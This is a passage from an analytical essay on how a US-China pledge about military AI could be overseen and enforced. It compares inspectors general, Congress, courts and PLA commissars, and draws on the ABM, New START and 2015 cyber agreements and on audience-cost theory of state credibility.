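Suppose the rules require crews in a warning centre to check each sensor separately, but the crews stop doing so and just forward the computer's summary. An American officer could report this to an inspector general, who can examine records and question witnesses. The Pentagon has its own inspector general, as does each service. The law lets the defence secretary block the Pentagon inspector general's work on sensitive war plans or intelligence, but Congress must be told. Presidents can also remove inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump dismissed the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others.

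Congress can hold hearings, withhold money and send the GAO to review programs, which is how the public learned that some AI projects had neglected the Pentagon's own principles. Courts would contribute less to enforcement, because judges rarely second-guess military commands and the Lima statement gives nobody a right to sue.

The Pentagon has also judged its own compliance with international agreements. Bunn found in 1990 that the Pentagon was responsible for ensuring its missile defence tests obeyed the ABM Treaty, sometimes under secret interpretations of the treaty's terms. He wanted the State Department and other agencies to share the task because of what he called the inevitable problems of self-regulation.

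In China self-regulation goes further, because the PLA's commissars and discipline inspectors answer to the same commission as the officers they watch. Saunders notes that Admiral Miao Hua, who kept the political files on senior officers and recommended them for promotion, was himself purged. Unlike an American inspector, a commissar in the warning centre works there every day and might see the crew skipping its checks, though he would probably need training to understand why that mattered. If Xi treated the pledge as a matter of party discipline, punishment could be swift, but fear of it would also give the crew a reason to hide the skipped checks.

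| Who oversees | Misuse of AI they could detect | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| **US inspectors general** | A unit that skips required checks, if someone complains or the records show it | Practices that the defence secretary keeps off limits |
| **Congress and GAO** | Programs that ignore written rules or lack trained testers | Secrets that few members see, or that the majority prefers not to investigate |
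| **US courts** | Disobedience or contract fraud, once someone brings a case | Whether a president is keeping a political commitment |
| **CMC discipline inspectors** | Bribes to accept faulty software, or false test results | Honest overreliance on a program |
| **Political commissars** | Officers who openly disregard a party order | Faults in the software itself |

No Chinese body in the table could hold Xi to a promise he had decided to break. Congress could in principle hold a president to one, and has come close. In 1985 the Reagan administration announced a new interpretation of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed much wider testing of defences in space. Senators objected that they had approved a different treaty in 1972, and in 1987 Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional interpretation did not allow. The senators could cite what officials had told the Senate during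 ratification, whereas the Lima statement left no such record.

### Agreements that weakened or ended

Many agreements lapse without anyone proving a violation. The 2024 Geneva talks on AI between the United States and China ended when the Biden administration left office, and the two governments did not hold another session for 28 months. Asia Society mainly blames the lack of an institution with technical knowledge and authority over advanced models. This may give staffing too much weight, since a new president can ignore experts as easily as diplomats. The Trump administration kept most of the earlier American promise about human control even though the talks had ended.

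The 2015 agreement on cyber theft weakened in a different way. That September, Barack Obama and Xi promised that neither government would steal trade secrets through computer networks to help its own companies. The American security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply. But the fall had begun in 2014, before the agreement, so Xi's military reforms or American indictments of PLA officers may explain part of it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied. CNAS says China has a poor record on bilateral commitments and cites this agreement as an example.

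In 2014 American prosecutors charged PLA officers, but in the best-known indictment of 2018 they charged hackers who allegedly worked with the Ministry of State Security. If the charges were right, the army may have largely stopped while another agency took over the work. An AI pledge that named only the PLA could lead to the same result, for example if an intelligence agency ran the automated cyber operations.

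New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, broke down in stages. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to resume them. That November it postponed a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission, which had a role like the SCC's. Erath (2022) argues in *Russian Strategy and Missing the Point* that Moscow was using the treaty as leverage over Western support for Ukraine. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, and the United States responded by withholding data and notifications. Both governments said they would stay within the limits on warheads. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 because its text allowed only one extension, which had already been used.

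American retaliation did not bring the Russian inspectors or data back. Gorbachev had wanted something from Washington that the radar was blocking, but Putin cared more about Ukraine than about the treaty. China made a similar choice in 2024 when it ended nuclear talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Either side could likewise stop attending a consultative body on AI for reasons unrelated to AI.

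Agreements also depend on people who remember what the two sides meant. American officials change with each administration, on a known date, and can brief their successors. China's representatives used to change less often, but the purges have removed many of them without warning. A newly promoted general might deny in good faith that his predecessor had accepted an American definition. Saunders expects that younger, better-educated officers could improve the PLA over the medium term, so they may eventually understand AI better than their predecessors did. American negotiators would still have to start again with them, and would be wise to get every interpretation in writing.

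### Whose promises are more credible

Political scientists have long argued about whether democracies make more credible promises. In a 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, James Fearon described what became known as *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers at home after making a public commitment and then backing down. He expected these costs to be higher in democracies, where voters can remove a leader. Fearon was writing about threats in a crisis, but the reasoning also applies to agreements. Legislatures and a free press add to the damage by exposing breaches.

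A simple calculation shows how exposure matters. Let *g* be what a leader gains by secretly breaking a promise, *d* the chance that the breach becomes public and *c* the political cost if it does. Looking only at these costs, the leader does better to keep the promise if

*d* × *c* > *g*

Suppose a secret breach is worth 10 points to either leader and, using the same invented rates as before, has a 30 percent chance of leaking in the United States and a 5 percent chance in China. The penalty for exposure would have to exceed 33 points to deter an American president and 200 points to deter a Chinese leader. The American promise would therefore be more credible even if both leaders faced equally angry audiences.

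When a leader abandons a promise openly, *d* is already 1 and leaks no longer matter. The political penalty then depends on how much the public cares, and the American public has often cared little. George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002 and won re-election two years later. Trump left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Few voters are likely to punish a president for abandoning a promise about software in a warning centre. Openness therefore protects China better against secret American cheating than against a new president who announces a change of policy.

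Studies of alliances also give mixed evidence on whether democracies are more reliable partners. Kurt Taylor Gaubatz found in 1996 that alliances between democracies lasted longer than others. In 2004 Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found that democracies were less likely than other states to come to an ally's aid in war, and suggested that changing majorities make their policies less steady. An alliance is a larger and more public commitment than a rule about software, so neither result applies directly to agreements on military AI.

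The argument that China will keep its agreements is based on continuity. Xi has led China since 2012, made the Lima promise himself and will probably deal with the next American president too, so he has reason to protect his reputation. China has also maintained its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first since 1964, through several changes of leader. But that policy is hard to test in peacetime, and Xi also made the disputed promise of 2015. His long tenure makes it clear who is responsible for a Chinese promise, but it is weak evidence that China will keep it.

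Autocrats can face audience costs too. Jessica Weeks argued in 2008 that party elites can punish a leader as effectively as voters if they can organise against him. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, partly over his foreign policy. By this reasoning, Xi's promises have become less credible as he has gathered power, because the purges have removed many of the people who could have punished him.

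Long continuity can also allow a violation to persist. The Soviet biological weapons programme continued under four leaders until Yeltsin, who had not built his career on defending it, ordered its end. New leaders can admit a predecessor's breach with less damage to their own standing. The United States has that opportunity every four or eight years, but a new president may also drop the agreement. China may not have it until Xi leaves office.
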